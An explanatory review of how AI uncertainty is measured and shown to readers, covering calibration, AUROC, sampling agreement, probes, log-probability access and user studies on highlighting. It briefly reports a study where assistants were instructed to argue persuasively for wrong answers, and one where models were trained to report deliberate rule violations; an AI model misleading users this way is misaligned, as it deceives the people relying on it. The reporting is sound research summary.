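# Methods for communicating model uncertainty to readers of AI-generated text

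## What would a reader need to know about a model's confidence?

Uncertainty communication means telling people how likely information is to be right. Weather forecasters do it with percentages, and doctors do it with phrases such as "most likely". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually do it much less. They write false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) notes that models often deliver hallucinations in an authoritative tone. Designers have tried four main ways of warning the reader: colouring the doubtful words, putting a score or label beside the answer, hedging in the text itself, and explaining what is doubtful and why.

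Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the fossil collector Mary Anning and gets this answer: "Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. She died there in 1851." The birth year is right, but Anning died in 1847. Nothing in the grammar or tone distinguishes the two sentences, so a reader who doesn't already know the dates has no reason to check one rather than the other. Here is the same answer with each kind of signal added (the score is invented, and bold type stands in for a red background).

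| Signal | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Coloured words | Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. She died there in **1851**. |
| Score beside the text | Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. She died there in 1851. *Confidence: 55%* |
| Hedge in the text | Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. I'm not sure, but I think she died there in 1851. |
| Stated reason for doubt | Mary Anning was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. She died there in 1851. *The year of death is doubtful: in repeated answers to this question the model sometimes gives 1847.* |

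The score covers the whole answer, so the reader learns that something may be wrong but not which date. A designer can fix that by scoring each span (a name, a date, a clause) separately. The colour and the hedge both mark the year of death, 1851, as doubtful, and the stated reason also gives a rival date to look up. But all these signals depend on an underlying measurement of confidence. If that measurement had been low for 1799 and high for 1851, the colour, the hedge and the stated reason would all have directed the reader to the wrong date.

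### Tokens, probabilities and what the reader never sees

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the chosen token is called the token probability, and software often reports its logarithm, the log-probability. A long word may take several tokens. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, give the example of "uncertainty", which a model might split into "un", "certain" and "ty". To get one figure for the word, they average the three log-probabilities and convert the average back into a probability. With token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the result is about 0.71.

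A token probability measures how strongly the model favoured a piece of wording, not how likely the claim is to be true. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, warn that it may not match what people think of as uncertainty. Readers mostly want a number or phrase for how likely the answer is to be right. Developers can derive this estimate from token probabilities, ask the model to rate its own answer, or ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

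Readers see none of this in ordinary chat. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured what people infer from the prose alone. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers from three models of the time, each with the model's usual explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, which was only 50% to 63% on the questions the researchers had chosen. A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate, so readers do look for signs of reliability in the text, but at least one sign they use, length, can mislead them.

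People seem to learn very little from an assistant's track record about whether to believe it unless they are told which of its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the person already held with confidence. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record won people over 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. When they revealed nothing, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. The assistants were instructed to argue for falsehoods, so the result may not carry over exactly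 to a model that errs by accident. Still, the condition without feedback is closer to ordinary use, since somebody who asks a chatbot for a date is rarely told afterwards whether the answer was right.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be accurate in one way but useless in another. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, 12 of them correctly, and two programs each give those answers confidence scores.

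| Scorer | Score given | Number of answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

A reader needs to know whether a model's confidence scores are calibrated and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores are calibrated when they match the share of answers that turn out right. Suppose scorers A and B rate the same 20 answers, 12 of which are right. A gives every answer 0.6. B gives 0.9 to ten answers, nine of them right, and 0.3 to the other ten, three of them right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's scores help a reader decide which answers to check. A reader with time to check ten would catch seven of the eight errors by checking those B scored 0.3. With A's scores, the reader could only pick ten at random and would catch four errors on average.

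Unlike A, B has discrimination, the ability of its scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scorer would reach 1. Here there are 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under A every pair ties, which gives 0.5. Under B the right answer scores higher in 63 pairs, the two tie in 30, and the wrong answer scores higher in 3, which gives (63 + 15) / 96, or about 0.81.

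Yona and colleagues also use a constant score of 0.6 to show that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. They report from earlier studies that AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. B therefore fairly represents the results of a good method, including its failures. One false answer has a score of 0.9, and three of the ten answers the reader stops to check were right.

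Discrimination without calibration causes a different problem. A third scorer might give 0.99 wherever B gives 0.9, and 0.90 wherever B gives 0.3. The answers would stay in the same order, so AUROC would still be 0.81. But a reader who saw "90%" next to an answer would probably not check it, although seven in ten of the answers with that score would be wrong. Colouring the most doubtful words can work with only a good ranking, but a printed percentage also needs to be calibrated.

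### Measuring what readers do

Calibration and discrimination describe a model's confidence signal, but whether that signal helps depends on how readers respond to it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting or checking wrong ones. These terms describe behavior rather than feelings, so a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole is overrelying on the tool, whatever they think of it. The example comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

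The usual experiment comes from older research on how people take each other's advice. A participant sees a question and the AI's answer, then gives their own answer. Kim and colleagues ran a large version with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer. A fictional AI search engine gave four right answers and four wrong ones, and participants could follow its links or search the web. One group saw plain answers, two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, and a fourth group worked without the AI. The researchers recorded whether each final answer matched the AI's (agreement), whether it was correct (accuracy), how long it took, and whether the person clicked a link. They also asked participants how confident they were, which sources they had used, and how much they trusted the system.

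Agreement is the most common of these measures of reliance and the easiest to misread. People who saw plain AI answers agreed with them 80.9% of the time, but people who never saw them gave the same answers 58.4% of the time, so much of the apparent reliance is coincidence. Access to the AI raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% when the AI was right and cut it from 64.7% to 33.0% when the AI was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who answers wrongly when the AI is wrong has agreed with it, so people with access agreed with its wrong answers 67% of the time, while people without access made the same mistakes 35% of the time. The difference of about 32 points is a better estimate of the harm than either figure alone.

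In a longer version of the design, people give an answer before they see the AI's and can revise it afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. It lets researchers count how often people with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice, and how often people with a right first answer kept it despite bad advice. Kim and colleagues chose the one-step version because they didn't expect participants to know the answers on their own, and a guessed first answer is little evidence of a person's judgment.

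Both versions fit a yes-or-no question much better than a paragraph. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a reader may rely on one part of a chatbot's answer and reject another, and that influence can build up over several turns. The reader of the Anning answer might copy down 1799 but look up 1851, and a single record of "agreed" or "disagreed" would miss that. The participants are often a poor match too. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers, not people who do the task for a living.

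### Why trust ratings are not enough

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system, but a fall in these ratings doesn't necessarily mean a warning worked. In the 20-answer example, a reader who trusts nothing avoids all eight errors but also rejects 12 correct answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes how people with low trust are more likely to disregard correct recommendations, while people with high trust are more likely to accept incorrect ones. A useful signal would lower reliance on the wrong answers and leave reliance on the right ones roughly unchanged. Average trust scores and average agreement rates can't show whether that happened.

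Ratings and behaviour can also change independently. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw plain answers (74.8% against 80.9%), but their beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly differed (3.86 against 3.90 on a five-point scale). Their stated willingness to use it was lower (2.91 against 3.25). If the study had included only one of these two questionnaires, the effect it found on trust would have depended on which one.

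Jones and colleagues found a wider gap in the opposite direction. Their first experiment included people whose assistant argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and who learned this after each one. These people still followthe assistant on 61% of the final questions, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 in a survey at the end. The final question was the one each person had been least sure about, and someone with no better idea may well follow an adviser they distrust.

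Convenience also affects how much people rely on AI. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI even though they named hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust it. The paper attributes this reliance partly to social factors, which favour an AI over a human expert even when the expert seems more competent. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite the wish to save time and effort.

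It is hard to say how closely people's trust in an AI is related to their reliance on its answers. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people judged eight claims with an AI fact-checker, and for each claim chose between using its verdict and doing more research. Across all participants, those with higher trust used the verdict more often, but the correlation was only moderate (0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation). The paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure, so that figure deserves caution. People with lower trust reported using the underlying evidence more, though this correlation was weaker.

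Checking is probably the behaviour that a warning should change most directly, but self-reports of checking are especially unreliable. In the AI groups that Kim and colleagues studied, participants claimed to have read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but the software recorded a click on a link for only 31% to 35%. Faulty memory or a wish to look diligent may explain some of the difference. Some of it comes from what people count as reading. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

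## Where does the confidence signal come from, and how good is it?

Developers can get the confidence score behind a warning in four ways. They can read the token probabilities, ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, ask the model how sure it is, or train a small second program on the model's internal activity.

### Token probabilities

A model computes token probabilities anyway in order to write, so this signal costs almost nothing. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, write the probability of token number i as p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁). Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens the model has already written. Multiplying these values gives the probability of the whole answer:

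p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores, even when each token is equally probable. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.73, and thirty give 0.04. Many developers therefore average the probabilities over the whole answer, as they do for the pieces of a long word, which gives 0.9 in both cases.

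Averaging has the opposite fault, because it hides a single low-probability token. Take a sentence of 20 tokens in which 19 have a probability of 0.99 and the year, counted here as one token, has 0.3. The averaged score is 0.93, so few readers would suspect the year. The product is 0.25, which is low enough to suggest a problem but doesn't show where it is. Scoring each span separately avoids both problems.

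Entropy also accounts for the tokens the model didn't choose, by measuring how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary: H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If five other tokens have 0.1 each, it is 1.50 nats. Entropy therefore distinguishes a choice between two equally likely tokens from one with no clear alternative, even though the chosen token's probability is the same in both cases.

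All of these figures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. In an example from Herbold and Lemmerich, a model asked for the capital of Scotland might answer "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" or "It is Edinburgh", so it divides its probability between "The" and "It" even if it has no uncertainty about the city. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a sentence that calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist and dates her Nobel Prize to 1901 instead of 1903. The word "physicist" is correct but gets a moderate uncertainty score because it was not especially predictable. Words such as "was" and "a" also get scores, which are of no use. A program that turned such scores directly into colours would mark some words only because the model could have phrased the sentence differently.

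### Agreement among repeated answers

Comparing whole answers avoids much of the wording problem. Suppose a developer asks a model ten times when a town's library opened, and it answers 1961 seven times, 1962 twice and 1958 once. The simplest score is the share of samples that agree with the answer shown to the reader. If that answer is 1961, the score is 0.7, which is a direct estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence.

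Another score is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide notice in 2024. A program first sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning. It usually does this with a language model that judges whether each of two answers implies the other, so "1961" and "It opened in 1961" end up together. Then it computes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. For the library this is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30.

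The sorting makes a large difference to the entropy. Suppose four of the seven answers read "1961" and three read "It opened in 1961". A program that compared exact wordings would count four kinds of answer, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and calculate an entropy of 1.28, which overstates the doubt by 60%. Somebody also has to decide which differences count. "1961" implies "the early 1960s", but not the reverse, so a strict program would put them in separate clusters, while a tourist might consider them the same answer.

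Agreement and entropy can also rank questions differently. If the ten answers had split evenly between 1961 and 1962, the entropy would be 0.69, lower than the 0.80 of the original case, even though support for the displayed answer would have fallen from 70% to 50%. The plain share is easier to interpret as a label beside one particular answer, because entropy describes how unsettled the whole question is.

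Both scores depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model picks the year in a single step, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to about 0.35, although the model has no new information about the library. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that choosing a temperature in effect means choosing a different language model. A warning threshold that works at one temperature may therefore fail at another.

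They also treat the wording of the question as a separate source of uncertainty. People might type "What is the capital of Scotland?" or just "capital scotland", and the answers may differ in ways that ten samples from one fixed wording can't reveal.

A program has to compare long answers claim by claim, because two biographies of the same person almost never have the same meaning as a whole. Zhang and colleagues generate 20 samples and ask a second language model whether each sample supports, contradicts or does not mention a given claim. The uncertainty score is the share of contradictions among the samples that take a position. If nine samples support a claim, three contradict it and eight leave it out, the score is 3/12, or 0.25. An answer with 15 claims needs 300 of these judgements, in addition to the 20 extra answers.

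### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model for a number from 0 to 100, or for a label such as "very likely", takes little computation. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a variant called P(True) in 2022. It shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. Yona and colleagues cite that work and a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues as evidence that developers can extract well-calibrated confidence from language models.

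Most people would take a stated 90% as the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested that assumption with a design from animal research, in which a rat makes a choice and then decides whether to wait for a reward. Four models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence without knowing what would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to pass it on to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know".

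The ratings predicted this later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran measured both with AUROC on the same questions. For ratings on a labelled scale, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the choice than for correctness across all eight combinations of model and question set. For log-probabilities, the typical difference was only about 0.02. Log-probabilities also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for scores out of 100. Gemma 4 scored more than 98% of its answers at 100 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, although none of the four models got half of those questions right.

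The gap might arise even if the ratings contained only information about truth, because a model that declined to answer whenever its rating fell below some threshold would have ratings that predicted its choice very well. To test this, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything that log-probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the model's choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This is good evidence for a separate component in the ratings, though it assumes that log-probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether it is right.

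The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and on much harder questions. Kumaran also altered Gemma 4's internal activity along a direction associated with its stated confidence, and this changed how readily the model withheld answers. So a stated 90% is better evidence that a model won't withhold its answer than that the answer is right. Withholding is still related to correctness, because in every combination the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

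### Probes that read hidden states

A language model processes text through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these hidden states, such as whether a claim is doubtful.

SpanUQ, the probe that Zhang and colleagues built, learns to predict the outcome of repeated sampling without doing the sampling. They trained it in three steps:

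1. Qwen3-14B, an open model of modest size, wrote one main answer and 20 random samples for each of about 17,500 prompts.
2. A second language model split each main answer into claims and checked them against the samples, which gave every claim an uncertainty score from 0 to 1.
3. The probe received only the hidden states of the main answer, from three of the model's 40 layers, and learned to find the claims and predict their scores.

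After training, the probe reads a new answer once. Each of its 32 slots can mark where a span begins and ends and give it a score. The program discards unneeded slots. Spans may overlap, so one name can belong to two claims. The probe adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to process the text.

The AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94 that Zhang and colleagues report for SpanUQ across five models isn't comparable to the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in earlier work. SpanUQ's AUROC measures how well the probe predicts whether the model will contradict itself, not how well it predicts whether a claim is true.

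In a separate, fairer test, five human annotators checked 2,000 spans and marked 18.6% as incorrect. For each method, Zhang and colleagues then removed the 20% of spans it rated most doubtful and counted the errors in the rest.

| Method | Share of remaining spans that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Random removal | 18.6% |
| P(True) | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 16.1% |
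| Token entropy | 15.2% |
| SpanUQ | 10.5% |

Out of every 100 spans, the 20 that SpanUQ rates most doubtful contain about 10 of the 19 errors. If a page highlighted those 20, about half of the highlights would be false alarms and nearly half of the errors would stay unmarked. That is still much better than chance, since 20 random highlights would catch about four errors.

The comparison puts some of the rival methods at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues tested sampling, stated confidence and P(True) with one score for each entire answer, so these methods could not identify a wrong date in an otherwise sound paragraph. Sampling would probably do better if it scored each claim, which is how SpanUQ got its training data. With P(True), the model also replied "True" for 93.8% of claims, which left very little to distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones.

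### Which signals commercial models still provide

The best methods are of little use to a developer who can't get the data they need.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Log-probabilities of the answer | Almost none |
| Token entropy | Log-probabilities of the rival tokens as well | Almost none |
| Repeated samples | The ability to ask again | About ten times the original cost for ten samples, plus the comparison |
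| Stated number or label | The ability to ask | One short question |
| P(True) | Log-probabilities of the follow-up answer | One short question |
| Probe | Hidden states, so in practice a model the developer runs | Very little, after expensive training for each model |

Log-probabilities have become hard to obtain from the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Developers who want the probabilities must therefore use a less capable model and switch off its reasoning.

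Older OpenAI models give more access to token probabilities, but not reliably. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 could get the log-probability of each chosen token. On most of these models, however, requests for two or more alternative tokens failed with a server error, and developers need those alternatives to compute entropy.

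Google has also withdrawn log-probabilities from its newest models. On its developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why neither model returned them, and a reply said this is intended for all Gemini 3 models. Developers in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, say the feature worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 until it stopped one day. Reports about the older Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from its Flash version, but a developer in the other thread no longer could. For Claude, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probabilities among the settings that have no effect when developers call the model through OpenAI's software library.

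Even full access to token probabilities would help less with reasoning models, because they have usually written their conclusion in their reasoning before the visible answer begins. The token "1961" in the answer mostly repeats that conclusion, so its probability may be close to 1 however uncertain the conclusion was.

Companies that sell confidence scores have had to find alternatives to token probabilities. Extend's *Confidence Scores* describes a document extraction product that is phasing out its score based on token probabilities. Newer versions return an empty value for that score. Extend recommends a different score, which measures how reliably the software recognised the printed characters, not whether the language model picked the right figure. Box computes the confidence scores in its extraction product from the agreement among several model responses.

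Repeated sampling still works on closed models, with some restrictions. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so developers must use the level of randomness OpenAI has set.

### How well the signals find errors

The AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85 comes mainly from older models. Yona and colleagues draw on three sets of results. Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task. In a study of medical questions, the best result for GPT-4 was also 0.79. For biographies by GPT-4o-mini, which contain many obscure facts, the figure was only 0.68 to 0.72. Kumaran's 2026 results for log-probabilities fall in or below that range. None of these results come from the strongest models of late 2026.

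Newer models store more facts, and Yona and colleagues argue that this accounts for most of the progress on factual questions, while better detection of gaps in that knowledge accounts for much less. They conjecture that models may never perfectly separate their true answers from their false ones. If they are right, later models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes will be about as hard to spot as before.

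A simulation by Yona and colleagues shows the limits of a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.8. The simulated model answers every question, gets 25% wrong and has a well-calibrated confidence score. A developer who withholds the least confident answers to cut the error rate to 5% also withholds many right ones, because right and wrong answers often have similar scores. The last column applies the paper's percentages to 100 questions, 75 of which the model would answer correctly.

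| AUROC | Right answers lost | Out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 39 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 21 |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | fewer than 4 |

These numbers depend on how the simulation distributes the scores, and a real model with the same AUROC could do somewhat better or worse. But the trade-off also appears in practice. Yona and colleagues plotted published results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while others avoided errors by declining to answer many questions. No model combined high coverage with high accuracy.

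Attaching a warning to doubtful answers instead of withholding them lets readers see those answers, but it doesn't make the confidence signal more accurate. In the simulation, at an AUROC of 0.71, the same 39 right answers would get a warning. Readers would then have to decide how seriously to take warnings that are often wrong. The developer could warn less often by setting a stricter threshold, but would then miss more of the errors.

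Good calibration is no protection against this: in several studies that Yona and colleagues cite, it was only weakly correlated with discrimination.

### Confident errors

Suppose the library opened in 1962, but the model learned the wrong date from its training data and answers 1961 in all ten samples. Agreement is 100% and the semantic entropy is 0. The token probability will probably be high, and so will the confidence the model states when asked. A reader would see no colour, a high score and no hedge.

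More sampling doesn't help, because the eleventh answer will also be 1961. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SpanUQ has the same limitation because it learned from samples. Their human annotations give some idea of how often this happens. Of the claims that the samples contradicted least, 5.8% (about one in 17) were wrong, compared with 87.6% of the claims that nearly all samples contradicted. Agreement is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of truth. The error rate among claims with high agreement is likely to vary with the model and the subject, and to be higher where a mistake is common in the sources a model learned from.

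Inconsistency can also mislead, since 22.3% of the claims with high uncertainty scores were factually correct. Zhang and colleagues examined these claims and found that the model really had contradicted itself in about 89% of cases. In those cases, the score had correctly measured the inconsistency, and the model had happened to write the correct version.

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that a model's hidden states contain the truth even when its answers don't. Yona and colleagues point to studies in which probes trained to detect true statements worked poorly on new kinds of material. They also cite an attempt to train models to report their own failures: the models learned to report deliberate rule violations, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations. They think the model often lacks the information that would expose the error. But the probes' poor results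 could also have a simpler cause, such as too little variety in the training examples, so the question is still open.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Yona and colleagues review several studies in which it increased hallucinations or made models less likely to decline questions they couldn't answer.

A model needs new information to correct a confident error, either from further training or from an outside source such as a search engine. But a system that searches only when its confidence is low will not look up the library's date, because none of its own signals indicate that 1961 is wrong.

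## Does colouring uncertain words help readers?

Colour is the most direct way to show readers token probabilities, because the model already computes one for every token and software only has to turn it into a shade. *Llama-Annotate* (Schultheis and John, 2024) presents a tool that displays the model's confidence in each token and the other tokens it could have written there.

Results with readers are mixed. Highlighting improbable tokens gave programmers no measurable benefit, and on logic questions it may have made people more wary of both good and bad advice. Highlighting worked much better in a product search experiment, but the researchers had set it up so that the numbers marked in red were usually wrong.

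### From probability to colour

Villavicencio and colleagues coloured their answers in five steps:

1. The software drops punctuation and formatting symbols.
2. It averages the log-probabilities of the tokens that make up each word.
3. It converts the average into an uncertainty score, 1 − exp(average).
4. It shades the word's background red, with a darker red for a higher score.
5. It colours only the words whose score exceeds a threshold, which the reader can adjust.

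The tokens in the earlier three-token word have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average log probability converts back to a probability of 0.71, so the word's uncertainty score is 0.29. The word turns pale red if the threshold is 0.25 but stays plain if it is 0.3.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) scored each token separately so that averaging could not hide a doubtful one. They used strong red for log-probabilities below −1 (a probability under about 0.37) and light pink for those below −0.5 (under about 0.61). They then adjusted the colouring by hand, for example by extending it to the whole word when only part was highlighted. In the three-token example, the middle token has a log-probability of −0.693, so the whole word would turn pink. The same word can therefore be coloured or plain depending on choices that readers don't see.

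### Why the wrong words light up

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts, so a harmless word can be coloured more strongly than an error. Suppose a model has written "Anning was a" and gives "skilled" a probability of 0.4, "careful" 0.35 and "dedicated" 0.25. All three are reasonable descriptions, but if the model writes "skilled", the word gets an uncertainty score of 0.6. If the model then gives the wrong year of death a probability of 0.7, the year scores only 0.3, and the adjective is a darker red than the error. An error the model is confident in, such as a false date learned in training, would stay uncoloured at almost any threshold.

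An error can also span several words. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the phrase "born in Paris" is false as a unit, but a word-by-word highlighter scores each word separately.

Most words in an answer also reveal little about whether it is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) examined hidden states in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that a probe detected errors best at the "exact answer tokens", which are the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In a reply about when Mary Anning died, these are the tokens of the year. A program that colours every improbable word applies the same rule to the year and to the rest of the sentence.

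### A test with programmers

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters which tokens are coloured. They gave 30 programmers at a large US technology company three short tasks, such as writing a function that converts a number to base 7. For each task, OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, had already produced a flawed solution, and participants had ten minutes to correct it. Each participant did one task without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

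The researchers predicted edits with what they call an edit model, which here was a simple count. Nine other programmers had corrected the same solutions, six for each task. A token's score was the share of those six who changed or deleted it. The researchers highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters over the three tasks. To make the comparison fair, they set the probability threshold at 0.694, which highlighted 205 characters.

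| | No highlights | Least probable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Participants who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | n/a | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

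People finished about 10% faster with the edit model's highlights than with probability highlights (p = 0.003). They also finished about 7% faster than with no highlights, though this difference is less certain (p ≈ 0.07). The time limit probably made the benefit look smaller, because it cut off far more people in the other two conditions. The differences in tests passed look large but are not statistically significant with so few participants.

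Programmers changed 65% of the tokens chosen by the edit model when those tokens were coloured and 47% when they were not, so the colour had some effect, though programmers would have changed many of these tokens anyway. For the least probable tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%. Programmers largely ignored those highlights, with some reason. Many fell on correct keywords such as "class", "if" and "return", and in one task the highlights did not mark obvious errors such as a word that does not exist in the programming language. One participant saw so many highlights that they dismissed them as noise.

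Participants rated even the better highlights as only neutral for usefulness. They complained that they couldn't tell from a coloured token whether to delete it, add something or rewrite the line.

The edit model also had an advantage that no real product would have, because the researchers built it from corrections to the same solutions it highlighted. A coding assistant would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a model on the records that coding assistants keep of users' changes. But that model would highlight some code that users change only for reasons of taste, such as variable names, and it would miss the mistakes that users overlook.

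### Logic questions: more caution, little more accuracy

Bo and colleagues tested probability highlights on a larger group and a different kind of problem. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. After answering each question, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about half the time, and answered again. About a hundred people saw the advice with red and pink highlights, and a similar number saw it without them. The researchers analysed the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

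| | Plain advice | Highlighted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 52% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 44% | 62% |

The improvement in resisting wrong advice was statistically significant. People also followed right advice less often, and although that drop was not significant, it was nearly as large, so the highlights may mainly have made people less willing to take any advice. Bo and colleagues also divided the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. That ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.35 with the highlights, an increase that could easily be chance. Putting the same reminder to verify the information under every answer raised it to 1.62, a significant improvement.

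The highlights also made people spend longer on the advice and rate it as less accurate and less helpful. People who saw them gained more confidence from wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than from right ones.

Two features of the task probably made the highlights less useful. An argument can go wrong at a step whose words the model gave high probability, and the highlights would not mark that step. Participants were also told not to consult outside sources, so a highlight could make them doubt the advice without helping them resolve the doubt.

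Nor do coloured words always make people more cautious: in the comparison by Villavicencio and colleagues, they increased agreement with the AI.

### Search answers: readers check red numbers

Colours helped much more when people could ask again. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 120 people choose delivery vehicles using a search tool that ran on GPT-3. In each of three tasks, participants had to find which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. The tool coloured only the measurements. One group saw red on numbers with a probability of 50% or less, another saw red on those and green on the rest, and a third saw no colours.

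In the third task, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up when the question was about the space with the seats folded down, an error that was easy to miss. Only 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw red alone and 58% of those who saw red and green. All three groups did well in the first two tasks, where the model's answers were mostly right.

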